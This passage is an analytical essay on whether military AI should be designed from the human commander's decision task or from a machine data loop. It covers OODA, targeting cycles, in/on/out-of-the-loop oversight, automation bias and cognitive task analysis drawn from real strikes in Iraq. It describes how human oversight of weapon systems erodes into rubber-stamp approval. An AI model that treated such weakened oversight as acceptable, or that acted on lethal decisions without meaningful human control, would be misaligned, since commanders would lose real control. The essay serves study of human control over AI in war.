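# Human-centred decision cycles and machine-centred loops in the design of military AI

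## What is a decision loop, and whose loop is it?

A decision loop, or decision cycle, is a sequence of steps that a person, an organisation or a machine repeats: take in information, work out what to do, do it, and take in information about the result. Military staffs, guided missiles and thermostats all work in such loops. When an armed force adds artificial intelligence (AI) to a decision about the use of force, it combines a human loop with a machine loop, and the designers have to start from one of them. The people who build, buy and study these systems disagree about which one.

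In an invented case, rockets are landing on a town, and a brigade commander has told her staff to stop the attacks. Intelligence officers study drone video, radar plots of the rockets' flight and reports from people in the area. They come to suspect a barn and propose it as a target. An analyst looks for signs of who else uses the place and finds a farmhouse forty metres away. A weapons planner picks a munition small enough to spare the house, and a military lawyer checks the plan against the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. The commander then decides whether the barn matters enough to strike, whether she believes the report, and whether to wait until dark, when the farm road is empty. She approves the strike, an aircraft carries it out, and the staff spend the next day finding out whether the rockets have stopped.

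The same strike can be described as a data path that starts with a drone's camera delivering thirty frames a second. A trained model marks objects in each frame and gives each one a label and a score, such as "launcher, 0.91". Another program links the marks from frame to frame into a track, compares the track with the radar's estimate of where the rockets came from, and raises the score. The barn then goes into a ranked list of candidates, the software matches it with an aircraft in range, and the match appears on a screen. An operator presses "approve". The coordinates go to the aircraft, the weapon falls, and the camera delivers new frames, which the model uses to compute whether the launcher is still there.

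Both descriptions are accurate. A designer who begins with the commander and her staff has to ask where software would help them, while one who begins with the data path already has a process that runs from end to end and has to decide where the person goes. Both descriptions are also incomplete, since the farmhouse enters the data path only if somebody has trained the model to mark houses, and the account of the staff's work doesn't explain how they could watch video from forty drones at once.

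### The engineer's loop

Control engineering is about making machines reach and hold a desired state. *Introduction*, a page on FBSwiki, the companion site to a textbook, describes its central concept as a feedback loop of sensing, computation and actuation. In a thermostat, for example, a sensor measures the room's temperature, and a controller subtracts the measurement from the set temperature to find the error. An actuator, here the boiler's switch, then changes the heat, and the sensor measures the new temperature. This return path is the feedback, and it is what makes the loop closed. A boiler that runs on a timer has no such path, so its loop is open. Feedback can handle disturbances that no designer foresaw, such as an open window, because the controller responds to the error whatever its cause. However, a badly designed loop can become unstable, and noise in the sensor can pass straight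 into the action.

People first entered these diagrams as parts. The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, traces the practice to the 1940s, when British and American researchers modelled the operators of tanks and aircraft with the same kinds of equations that they used for machines. By 1967 the method had reached the handbooks. Smith (1967), in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a NASA series whose tenth volume has the title *Man in the Loop*, gave this expression for a person who watches an error on a display and moves a control to reduce it:

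$$Y_p = K_p\,e^{-j\omega\tau}\,\frac{T_L\,j\omega + 1}{(T_n\,j\omega + 1)(T_I\,j\omega + 1)}$$

$Y_p$ relates what the operator does to the error he sees, for errors that swing back and forth at frequency $\omega$ ($j$ is the square root of −1). $K_p$ is the strength of his reaction. $\tau$ is the delay before he reacts, normally between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, and $T_n$ is the further lag of nerve and muscle, for which engineers commonly used 0.1 seconds. $T_L$ describes how far he anticipates the error, and $T_I$ describes how far he smooths it out. Once these terms had values, an engineer could put the expression in a box between the display and the control stick and work out whether the aircraft would fly steadily. The pilot is literally "in the loop" here, because the loop is open without him.

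Smith knew how much the formula left out. He wrote that hardware responds to the present error, whereas a person compares the state he wants with the state that will result if things continue as they are, and then plans a series of actions. Early aircraft were unstable without constant correction by hand. Once autopilots kept them steady, according to Smith, the pilot's main role changed from stabilising the aircraft to managing its systems. Engineers had developed missiles with no person in the control loop, but by 1967 they were removing some of the automation so that a person could take part.

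Computers took this change further. In what Sheridan calls supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits, and a computer closes the loop through its own sensors and actuators while the person stays in contact with it. A text from HFES, the American professional society for human-factors research, divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring the automation, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. None of these tasks is controlling the machine by hand, yet the supervisor is still said to be "in the loop". The phrase has also spread well beyond aircraft. *Humans in the Loop*, by the law scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), applies it to systems ranging from lethal drones to cancer diagnosis. Being in the loop meant doing the controlling for the pilot in the 1967 formula, but in the debate about weapons it usually means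 giving permission to a machine that does most of the rest.

### Boyd's loop

The other famous loop in this subject is OODA, which stands for observe, orient, decide and act. It comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown the F-86 jet in the Korean War. Much of his early interest was in speed. In a chart in *Boyds Big Ideas* (2010), a set of slides from Slightly East of New, a website about his work, he recommends a faster tempo than the adversary's or, better still, getting inside the adversary's loop. This means acting again before the adversary has made sense of the last move, so that one's own side seems unpredictable.

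Boyd was using the expression "OODA loop" by the mid-1970s, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, and in 1989 he was still describing four steps in a line. He didn't sketch the loop himself until June 1995. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* shows how different his sketch is from the four words in a circle that one of his associates presented to the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1989.

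Orientation dominates the sketch. In the version in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, the orientation box contains cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experiences, new information, and "analyses/synthesis", which means taking ideas apart and putting them together in new ways. Arrows for "implicit guidance and control" run from this box back to observation and forward to action, so that someone who understands a situation well can act without a separate decision. Boyd wrote "hypothesis" under "decision" and "test" under "action". In a passage reproduced in Slightly East of New (2014), he called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the point of main effort, because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. If two officers watch the same video of the barn, the one who grew up on a farm may see a hay trailer where the other sees a launch rail.

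The four-word version is far easier to turn into software, because each word names a step with an input and an output, and the sequence closely matches the engineer's sensor, controller and actuator. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, matches each step to technology. In present systems, he writes, satellites, drones and radar supply live feeds for observing. Orienting consists of pattern recognition and data fusion, which merges many feeds into one picture. Decision aids and simulations support deciding, and semi-automated networked systems do much of the acting. In the future version he sketches, machines perform all four steps with limited human oversight.

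A loop in this form also has an obvious measure, the time one cycle takes. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses this measure and counts AI as an advantage where it lets a military complete the loop faster than its adversary.

Boyd's own sketch is hard to translate into machine terms because it includes cultural tradition, for which there is no data feed. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, distinguishes the "simple" OODA loop from the "real" one and uses orientation to argue against automating command decisions. He also reports the views of critics, who find the concept too abstract to test and of little use outside air combat. He replies that Boyd never intended a rigorously tested model, and that the loop serves as an analogy for how commanders and their organisations adapt.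 That is a fair defence, but an analogy cannot settle how to design a system. When an officer or a contractor promises that AI will speed up the OODA loop, it is worth asking whether they mean the simple loop or Boyd's own version.

### From the commander's aim to the strike

Armed forces also have a more practical loop, the targeting cycle, which is the staff process that leads from a commander's aim, through finding and approving a target, to the strike and its assessment. US joint doctrine divides it into six phases: the commander sets objectives; the staff find, study and rank possible targets; planners work out which weapons or other means could produce the effect the commander wants; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the mission; and analysts assess the result, which feeds into the next round. To nominate a person, object or place is to propose it as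 a possible target, as the brigade's intelligence officers did with the barn. A planned round can take days. For targets that appear at short notice, the doctrine has a shorter sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) that a crew and a small staff can sometimes complete in minutes.

AI can enter at almost any of these points. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes AI as the next step in decades of work on precision weapons, one that moves sensing, targeting and parts of judgement deeper into the system.

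Three common phrases describe a person's position relative to a machine's decision loop. A person is in the loop if the system needs their approval for each action, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while they supervise and can stop it. A person is out of the loop if they have no part in the process once the system is running.

A decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts or recommends for a person who makes the decision, like the program that put the barn on the operator's screen. By contrast, the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The military ethicist Joseph Chapa quotes this definition in Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024).

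Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. An operator shows it by approving the barn only because the score is 0.91, or by overlooking a launcher in plain view because the software did not mark it.

### Two places to start

Human-centred design, in the narrow sense used in this dispute, starts with the decision task. Designers first describe what a person in a given post has to decide, and with what goals, information, time and authority. They add machine support to that task only afterwards. Machine-centred design starts with a machine loop, a process that takes in data, computes a result, acts or recommends, and takes in data again. Designers then give the person a role in that loop, such as approving, supervising or correcting. Chapa argues that people who speak of a "human in the loop" have already assumed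 that design starts with the machine, and that designers should start with the human task instead.

Whether a design is human-centred or machine-centred does not determine how much the machine does. A team that starts from the commander's task may conclude that software should handle nearly everything after she gives approval, while a team that starts from a detector may put a person at every decision point. Engineers use separate scales, called levels of automation, to describe how much work passes to the machine.

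The order of design often goes together with control over the finished system, but the two are distinct. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, classify systems by who controls them. In human-in-the-loop systems, the AI decides with guidance from people, as when a video service adjusts its recommendations after users correct them. In AI-in-the-loop systems, a person decides with help from the AI. For example, when a physician is about to prescribe oral steroids for a knee injury, a program reminds them that the patient has diabetes. The physician's practice would exist without the program, and Natarajan and colleagues consider this a critical difference between the two kinds of system. The same difference applies in the barn. Without software, the brigade staff could still decide, though perhaps slowly, while the data path would consist only of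 a camera and a button.

Natarajan and colleagues add that the two kinds of system are typically nested. Identifying a harmful interaction between two drugs is a fairly well-defined problem, so a machine can do it while people correct it. The diagnosis around it is much less defined and stays with the physician. A strike can be nested in the same way. The decision about the barn may belong to the commander throughout, while a detector used within it runs its own loop, in which an analyst confirms or rejects each mark. The brigade may have designed the outer process around the commander's task but bought the detector complete, including its approval button. Human-centred and machine-centred design are therefore the ends of a range, and the same system can look human-centred to the commander and machine-centred to the analyst.

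## Why should design start from the human task?

A plain statement of the case for starting with the human task comes from Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer with a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford. According to Air University Press' *Lt Col Joseph O. Chapa*, he has flown more than 1,400 hours as a pilot and instructor, and he was the first Chief Responsible AI Ethics Officer of the Department of the Air Force. In September 2024 he published "Please Stop Saying 'Human In-The-Loop'" with the Institute for Future Conflict, and in November he set out his reasoning in Providence. He wrote there that he had lost count of the panels and conferences at which a defence official reassured a worried audience that policy would always keep a human in the loop. US policy contains no such general rule, and Chapa thinks it would be the wrong safeguard anyway. His reasoning runs as follows:

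1. A weapon can involve more than one loop, and the same person can be in one of them and out of another.
2. Many people who say "human in the loop" don't specify which loop they mean, so their assurance is ambiguous.
3. The phrase also places the person relative to a machine's control loop. Whoever uses it takes the machine's task as given and fits the person around it.
4. War is a human endeavour.
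5. In a human endeavour, the person's task should come first, and the machine's place should follow from it.
6. Designers of military AI should therefore define what the person has to do and then ask where a machine is best placed to help, and officials should stop describing safeguards in terms of the loop.

Chapa attributes the idea that war is a human endeavour to people who paraphrase Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war, and writes only that if they are right, we would do well to put the human task first. He doesn't argue that the character of war should determine where design starts, though much of the case for starting from the human task depends on that link.

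He adds that he and several co-authors have made the argument at greater length elsewhere, but he does not name the work. It is probably "Humans and Hardware", a 2021 chapter by Dave Blair, Chapa, Scott Cuomo and Jules Hurst in Routledge's *The Conduct of War in the 21st Century*, since no other entry in Air University Press's list of his publications has several co-authors. The book's contents list gives the chapter's subtitle as "An Exploration of Blended Tactical Workflows using John Boyd's OODA Loop". If this is the right work, Chapa objects to loops that describe how a machine runs, but not to loops like Boyd's, which describes how people fight.

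### Which loop?

Chapa's example is the advanced medium-range air-to-air missile, or AMRAAM, which entered service in 1991. A fighter pilot uses the aircraft's radar to find a track, determines whether it is hostile, and releases the missile. The missile then guides itself to a preset volume of airspace, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and calculates the best course to intercept it. Whether the pilot is in the loop depends on which loop is meant, even though the weapon is the same. The pilot is outside the guidance loop, in which the missile senses the target and corrects its course, but inside a loop that also includes the decision to release the missile at that track.

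The same ambiguity applies to many existing weapons. David Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, counts the AMRAAM among thousands of air-to-air missiles that already home in on their targets with autonomous guidance. Anyone who wants to ban weapons without a human in the loop has to specify which loop they mean, or they risk banning much of what fighter aircraft carry today.

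More labels don't help much. Principles into Practice's *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a British training card made with the defence laboratory Dstl, uses Chapa's missile example and lists six positions: in, on, over, beside, out of and after the loop. A person "over" the loop has strategic oversight without detailed control, one "beside" it works in partnership with the machine, and one "after" it reviews the result. The card's definition of "in the loop" requires human input at every stage. The pilot gives no input after launching the AMRAAM, yet the card counts the decision to launch as a case of a human in the loop. The card does warn that all six labels depend on how widely someone draws the loop, and that a person's involvement can change during an operation.

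Politicians run into the same difficulty. A British armed forces minister argued that there "must be a human in the loop" and also that it must be possible to take the human out when required. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* treats this as a contradiction, but the two demands can be compatible if they refer to different loops. The minister could want a person to choose which enemy column a drone attacks, and still want the drone to steer itself once jamming has cut its radio link. It is unclear from the statement whether the minister meant this. Technology companies give similar assurances about civilian AI. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) found it just as unsettled who these humans are and where they fit, and one of the meanings in the article covers anyone who prompts a chatbot.

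### Words, order and authority

Three separate claims are easily confused. The first is that people should stop saying "human in the loop". The second is that designers should define the human task before the machine's. The third is that people should hold the power to decide on the use of force.

An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, shows how easily responsibility for the use of force is confused with control over it. It quotes Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, as saying that a human is always responsible for the use of force, then describes current policy as keeping a "human in the loop" for lethal decisions. But Hicks was talking about responsibility, and a commander can be responsible for a weapon that she launched an hour ago and can no longer recall.

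Chapa's objections to the phrase "in the loop" give only weak support to the claim that design should start from the human task. Naming the loop removes the ambiguity, as in "in the release loop and out of the guidance loop", but doesn't help a designer decide where to begin. Chapa's other objection, that the phrase gives the machine priority, offers more support but rests on grammar. People often describe one thing by its position in another without thinking that the other came first. For example, surgeons work "in the operating theatre", but hospitals built theatres for surgeons. The objection also fits the AMRAAM badly, because pilots were trying to shoot down other aircraft long before the missile existed. Its designers already had a human task to design for, yet it is still natural to say that the pilot is out of the guidance loop.

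Habitual use of the phrase may still do harm. If a procurement office writes "human in the loop" into a contract, the contractor can meet the requirement with a button. That seems plausible, but Chapa gives no case in which the wording misled a design team, and a contractor who had never heard the phrase could build the same button.

So the claim about order has to rest on the premise that war is a human endeavour. Johnson, Sweijs and Kitzen (2021) write in *The Conduct of War in the 21st Century*, the introduction to the volume that contains "Humans and Hardware", that war "is still driven by humans", though they note that some technologists and philosophers expect machines to take over the critical decisions. This is hard to dispute as a description of the present, but no rule for designers follows from it, since travel is a human activity too and engineers still laid out railways around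 the locomotive.

The premise supports starting from the human task only if it means that people ought to make certain decisions in war, or that they have duties no machine can take over. The Lieber Institute article gives the legal version, that the law of armed conflict binds the humans who plan and direct operations, while an AI system carries no legal or ethical burden. If the brigade commander has to judge whether the barn is worth the danger to the farmhouse, a designer should know what she needs for that judgement before choosing what the software will show her. This argument bases the order of design on her authority over the decision, and it is a much better reason to start with the human task than anything about the word "loop". Chapa comes close to it at the end of his essay, where he asks how to develop weapons that let commanders and operators obey the laws of war.

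Conversely, the order of design doesn't determine who has authority. A team that carefully studies the fighter pilot's task may still conclude that the missile should control the last seconds of an interception. Other writers accept one claim without the rest. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the US Defense Department should stop evaluating AI by whether a person is in or on the loop and should ask how, and to what extent, people keep control of a process or system. A reader could accept that argument in full and still begin the design with a working detector. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) also worry about the human role, but they keep the decision loop as their framework and try to show where autonomy erodes it.

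The claim about authority also has critics. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* disputes the intuition that a human in the loop matters more when the stakes are higher. It argues that oversight can sometimes catch mistakes in routine settings such as traffic management, where errors are visible, people can revisit decisions and delay does little harm. Oversight catches fewer mistakes in a crisis, where decisions have to be quick, information is incomplete and hesitation is harmful. The Lieber Institute article is harsher, and describes operators who approve machine-generated targets in seconds as laundering the machine's judgement through a human signature.

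Both articles make a good case against approval at the last moment, but not against human authority, since a commander can also exercise it earlier by setting the area, the hours and the kinds of target. Late approval also sometimes works. In Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet air defence officer who in 1983 judged that warnings of a nuclear attack were a malfunction. His job was to check a machine's output, a thoroughly machine-centred role, but he understood the system's limits and had thirty minutes. Leins and Kaspersen doubt that anyone supervising a system that decides in milliseconds could do the same. Petrov's case suggests that a person's knowledge and the time they have can matter more than whether the design started from the human.

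### Turning the phrase around

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanwashing* that Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for his work on human-centred AI, objects to putting people in the loop because the loop is peripheral. He would put computers there and keep people at the centre. The phrase "computers in the loop" expresses the same priority as Chapa's argument.

The AI-in-the-loop systems of Natarajan and colleagues, in which a person decides and the AI assists, resemble systems designed from the human task, but they need not be designed that way. Wilson and colleagues find it useful to distinguish them from human-in-the-loop systems, and report that Natarajan and colleagues associate AI-in-the-loop systems with the aim of collaboration and human-in-the-loop systems with automation. This distinction sorts finished systems by who decides, so it concerns authority more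 than where the design started. A hospital could buy a complete diagnostic program, built with no particular physician in mind, and still have an AI-in-the-loop system as long as its physicians made the diagnoses.

Wilson and colleagues reject the reversal to "computers in the loop" because people confuse two meanings of "loop". When a colleague keeps you in the loop, you receive information, and nobody expects you to act on most of it. An engineer's control loop has a return path and acts by default. Most decision systems, they argue, have no such return path. Information arrives from many places, and the outcome doesn't routinely flow back to each of them. "Computers in the loop" therefore reinforces the false belief that a loop exists. It also reduces the many ways of combining people and machines to the question of who is in and who is out.

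The point about the missing return path is fair for a program that sorts patients or loan applications. It is weaker for targeting, where the assessment of one strike shapes the next round and so closes the loop. Wilson and colleagues also allow one clear exception, interactive machine learning, in which people's corrections go back into the model and improve it. They add that such systems are far from being deployed where decisions have serious consequences, and that learning loops don't provide oversight.

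Wilson and colleagues' other objection, which applies fully to weapons, is that the terms "human in the loop" and "computers in the loop" don't specify who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene, or whether their intervention has any effect. For example, a person may give an opinion before or after seeing the machine's suggestion, and the machine may act unless somebody halts it or wait for an instruction. Adding a person also doesn't guarantee a better result. In a meta-analysis that Wilson and colleagues cite, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone.

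The new vocabulary in these proposals may not change much, because a competent team can use a bad phrase and still build a good system, and the reverse happens too. But wording can also matter outside design. Wilson and colleagues point to European law, where some rights to an explanation apply only if a decision rests solely on automated processing. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. Rules like these give a company a reason to describe its product as having a human in the loop and say no more about it. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. Their examples are civilian, and they don't count how often it happens.

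### What a better detector leaves undecided

A different argument for starting from the human task comes from economics and does not depend on any view about loops. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that human judgement matters more as machines make prediction easier. Prediction here means estimating something unknown from data, and judgement means working out what the possible outcomes are worth.

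The barn can show the difference. Suppose that the software puts the chance that it hides a launcher at $p$. Let $B$ be the good that a strike does if the launcher is there, and $C$ the harm that it does if the launcher is not. Leaving the law aside, a strike is worth making only if

$$pB > (1-p)\,C, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

A commander who considers a mistaken strike four times as bad as a correct one is good needs $p$ to be above 0.8 to justify a strike. The detector's score of 0.91 is then enough if it is a true probability, but such scores often aren't. If farm workers may be sleeping in the barn, she might put the ratio at nineteen to one, which raises the threshold to 0.95 and makes the same score too low. More video can improve $p$, but it can't determine what $B$ and $C$ ought to be.

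The argument for human judgement is strongest while detectors make predictions easy to produce but still make mistakes. A staff that used to study three sites a day might then receive three hundred scores, and somebody would have to weigh $B$ and $C$ for each one or fix a rule for all of them in advance. If the detector became so accurate that $p$ was always close to 0 or 1, the exact threshold would rarely matter, and the only judgement left would be whether a real launcher was worth hitting.

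The machine's prediction and the person's judgement may not be easy to separate in practice. Johnson, whose article on automating the OODA loop defends Boyd's richer version, expects the line between them to become more blurred, for cognitive, geopolitical and organisational reasons. For example, a programmer who hides every candidate scoring below 0.8 from the operator's ranked list has in effect decided that a mistaken strike is four times as bad as a correct one is good, probably without knowing it. A team that begins with the commander's task has a better chance of noticing this, because it has to ask her about $B$ and $C$ before anybody sets a cut-off. A team that begins with the detector could ask her too, but by then the software already has a default cut-off, and nothing requires the team to ask.

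### When the human process is the problem

Human staffs can be slow, tired and badly organised, and designers who start from present practice may only speed up a bad process. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, defends the "inalienable responsibilities of human command" but grants that withholding automation carries moral risks, as using it does. If a program could tell the farmhouse from the barn more reliably than an analyst at the end of a night shift, leaving that step to the analyst would lead to deaths, and the people who made that choice would bear some of the blame.

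The mission then seems a better place to start than the task. The brigade's aim is to stop rockets from hitting the town. Designers who start from the task of approving or rejecting strikes will build a better targeting screen, but starting from the aim might show them that sirens and shelters, or a patrol on the road that the rockets come in by, would do more good. Before either, Leins and Kaspersen, in the Carnegie Council article, would ask whether automation is a suitable, lawful and ethical answer to the problem.

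Chapa's defenders can reasonably reply that he writes of the human's task, and his argument does not tie that task to current procedure. A decision task includes the goals of the post, so a proper description of the commander's task already includes the mission and may differ considerably from what her staff does now. On this reading, starting from the mission is an early step in starting from the human task.

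However, the reply makes the order less strict than the slogan suggests. The AMRAAM pilot has to judge whether a track is hostile, a task that exists only because a radar computes the track. A team cannot finish describing the human task until it knows roughly what the machines can do, so it has to go back and forth between the two. The order then matters most where they conflict. If the detector nominates sites faster than the commander can weigh them, a team that puts her task first will slow the detector or filter its output, whereas a team that puts the detector first will give her less time for each site.

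## How is a system designed from the human decision task?

Designers who start from the human task need a description of it that they can build from, and "the commander decides whether to strike" is too vague for that. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors and cognitive engineering, the fields that study how people work with machines, have developed methods for producing a better one. The methods differ in detail, but the work usually goes through six steps, each of which leaves something on paper:

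1. Name the decision and the person who holds it, in a statement of a sentence or two.
2. Find out how skilled people make the decision. This yields timelines of real cases, tables of the cues people rely on, and diagrams of their reasoning.
3. List the information, time and authority that the decision needs, in a requirements table.
4. Mark on that table where people make mistakes or run short.
5. Place machine support at those points. The product is a plan of who does what, followed by sketches of the screens.
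6. Test the people and the machine together, which yields measurements and a list of changes.

### A depot with more than a hundred bunkers

In 2016 Hans Vreeland was the targeting officer of a small US Marine task force at Al Asad airbase in Iraq. In *Targeting the Islamic State*, Vreeland (2019) describes several months of work on a former Iraqi army depot where, according to intelligence reports, Islamic State was making and storing weapons. The depot covered more than 45 square kilometres and had more than a hundred large bunkers. He had to find out which ones the group was using. On 31 October aircraft from seven countries bombed the depot. Vreeland wrote the article to argue for military investment in AI, but it includes much of what a task analyst would want to know.

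The decision statement might read: "Which bunkers is Islamic State using, and is the evidence on each strong enough to nominate it?" Vreeland made that decision and then took the target through a separate approval process. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) suggests asking at this stage who makes the moral decisions and when, what those people need to understand, what information they have, and how little time they have. The wording of the statement matters a good deal, because a team that wrote "watch the drone video" would build a better video player, while "which bunkers are in use" leaves room for other sensors or no video at all.

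The second step usually relies on cognitive task analysis, a set of methods for finding out what people notice, know and decide as they work. In one common kind of interview, an expert recounts a difficult case. The interviewer then goes back over it, asking what the expert saw at each point, what they expected to happen, and what would have changed their mind.

Vreeland describes a case that would suit such an interview. His task force had nominated as a target an adobe house by the Euphrates where, according to extensive reporting, Islamic State was storing weapons before ferrying them across the river. Headquarters approved the strike on condition that the staff watch the house first, because civilians used the road in front of it. Two aircraft were about to begin their final approach when four men walked up from the river and went inside. The strike liaison phoned to ask whether the men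 were armed and whether the target was still valid. Vreeland couldn't tell if they had weapons, because they had been in view for only a few seconds and the picture was poor. But he had earlier seen groups of up to twelve men there, some armed, and the civilians on the road had never had anything to do with the house. He answered that the target was still valid, and the aircraft destroyed the house. He writes that he is still not certain the men were fighters.

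An analyst would record the earlier armed groups, the civilians' habits and the path from the river as cues, and would note that Vreeland relied far more on weeks of previous observation than on the live picture.

Cognitive work analysis examines the work and its limits before it examines how people think. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend it for identifying the stakeholders, tools, procedures and constraints in a setting. One of its diagrams is the decision ladder, devised by Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied control-room operators. It is shaped like a stepladder seen from the side, with boxes for mental activities and circles for what the person knows after each one. The left leg rises from an alert, through observation, to identifying what is going on. At the top, the person weighs what this means for their goals. The right leg descends from choosing a task, through planning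 it, to carrying it out. Experts seldom go through every step, so analysts also draw the shortcuts they take.

At the depot, the intelligence reports were the alert and watching the video was observation. "This bunker is in use" would be an identified state, near the top of the ladder's left leg. An officer who had already seen crates go into ten bunkers might glimpse a truck at the door of an eleventh and jump straight to nominating that bunker. The jump saves time but is a likely place for a mistake. If software reported "in use" by itself, the officer would start at that point on the ladder, and the designer could see from the diagram which observations he had not made.

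### What a machine could take over

The requirements for the depot and the house differ sharply. At the depot Vreeland had months, but too few people. A pilot flew a drone in circles over a tiny part of the site while an analyst beside him waited for something to happen. Vreeland then received a daily summary, watched the footage again at the noted times, although at least two people had already seen it, and copied still pictures into PowerPoint. At the house he had only minutes, and what he lacked was information. The plan that comes out of the fifth step could look like this:

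| Part of the work | What people ran short of | What a machine could do | What a person would still judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the depot | Drones and crews | Fly search patterns and combine several sensors | Where to look first, and for how long |
| Watching the video | Hours | Mark activity, with its time and place | Whether the activity means military use |
| Assembling the evidence | Hours | Collect the pictures for each bunker | Whether the evidence is enough to nominate it |
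| Checking the house before the strike | A clear view of the men | Follow the men from the river, using more than one sensor | Whether the target is still valid |

Vreeland suggests most of the entries in the machine column. He says Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video with machine learning, could cut the hours of watching. He is confident that with autonomous drones as well, searching the depot would have taken "weeks rather than months". This is one officer's estimate, published while he worked for Anduril, which sells autonomous systems to armed forces, and nobody has tested it by searching the depot both ways. He expects more from Maven and autonomous drones together than from Maven alone, which makes sense because faster video analysis can't find anything in parts of the depot that no drone is filming.

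The table also omits a dependency. When the phone rang, Vreeland was confident because he knew what normally happened at the house, and he had learned this from the same kind of routine observation that he would like to hand to a machine. An officer who received only a finished list of marks might have less to go on when he answered the phone. Careful designers would give him the history of the place in another form, such as a short replay of the past weeks, and then test whether he learned as much from it as he would have from observing the house himself.

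### Dividing the choice, or dividing the team

Filling in such a table for one depot is fairly easy, but designers would like a rule that also applies to other decisions. DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, propose one that divides the choice itself into four components: the alternatives, their possible results, and the probability and value of each result. Machines would supply the alternatives, results and probabilities, with occasional human input, and only people would assign the values.

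DeWees and colleagues use the example of a fighter pilot who can attack a missile site from close in or from a safer distance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software gives the close attack a 90% chance of destroying the site and a 10% chance of losing the pilot. For the distant attack it gives 60% and 2%. If destroying the site is worth $V$ and losing the pilot costs $L$, the expected values are

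$$\text{close: } 0.9V - 0.10L \qquad\qquad \text{distant: } 0.6V - 0.02L$$

The close attack is better only if $0.3V > 0.08L$, or $L < 3.75V$. Software can estimate the percentages, but somebody has to judge whether the pilot's life is worth more than 3.75 missile sites. DeWees and colleagues want commanders to state such judgements in points. A commander might give 1,000 points to sinking an aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter. She should be indifferent between sinking one carrier without loss and sinking two at the cost of two fighters, since both come to 1,000. If she strongly prefers one of these, her points are wrong and she should change them.

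The proposal starts from the human decision and still gives machines most of the work. It also lets people trace a trade-off to a named person. But the boundary between probability and value is less clear in Vreeland's case than in the pilot's. Whether the four men were fighters looks like a matter of probability, which DeWees and colleagues would give to the machine. Vreeland says that handling this ambiguity was his job, not a computer's. He seems to have been both estimating who the men were and judging how much doubt he could accept, and a better sensor would have helped only with the estimate.

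Timing is also a problem, because DeWees and colleagues let commanders enter their values in advance so that a system can act at machine speed. A commander who sets her points on Monday may not have thought of the fishermen who walk into the house on Thursday. Goldfarb and Lindsay, who advocate separating prediction from judgement, also warn in their 2020 Brookings paper that automating parts of a decision can make it harder for an organisation to reach one. A staff that has to agree on how many points a bystander's life is worth may argue for longer than a staff that never had to write the number down, though it may be better that they have the argument.

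Van Diggelen and colleagues divide tasks differently, by whether a decision is moral, meaning that it affects human values such as safety or privacy. They want people to make all the moral decisions. Their aim is meaningful human control, which requires people to understand a use of force well enough, and have enough time and power over it, for it to be their own act. To plan for this control, they draw ten team design patterns, small reusable diagrams that show how people and machines share a task and when it passes between them.

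Some patterns are very simple, such as a machine doing a task with no moral content. Others combine tasks over time. In one, a drone surveys an area at low altitude while a person monitors it. When she sees civilians, she takes over and decides whether to keep the drone low for a thorough search or send it higher to protect their privacy. In another, she forbids low passes over civilians before the flight, and the drone follows that rule. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control. It gives her more time to think but less knowledge of the situation, so they expect the best designs to combine prior control with a chance to adjust later. They also describe a machine that makes moral decisions by itself, which they regard as controversial and technically immature, and one that only recognises a moral question and passes it to a person.

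The strike on the house fits the pattern that combines an early decision with a late one, because headquarters approved the strike beforehand and Vreeland checked it at the last moment. By drawing this pattern, the designers would have seen that the late decision depended on a few seconds of poor video. Van Diggelen and colleagues stress that a handover works only if the person is ready for it and understands the situation, and that a pattern alone does not guarantee a good result.

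It is harder to say which tasks have no moral content. If software that marks activity in video misses a family sheltering in a bunker, the error goes into the evidence that Vreeland nominates from, even though marking activity seems to have no moral content. Van Diggelen and colleagues' strict definition of control rules out autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision, and a video detector clearly influences such outcomes. They admit that the line between carrying out a decision and making one cannot be clearly defined. A guided torpedo seems only to carry out a decision, a vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat seems to make one, and a naval mine that waits for a particular ship's sound is somewhere in between. Whoever draws the pattern for the depot has to decide where the detector belongs.

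### From the Vincennes to a display

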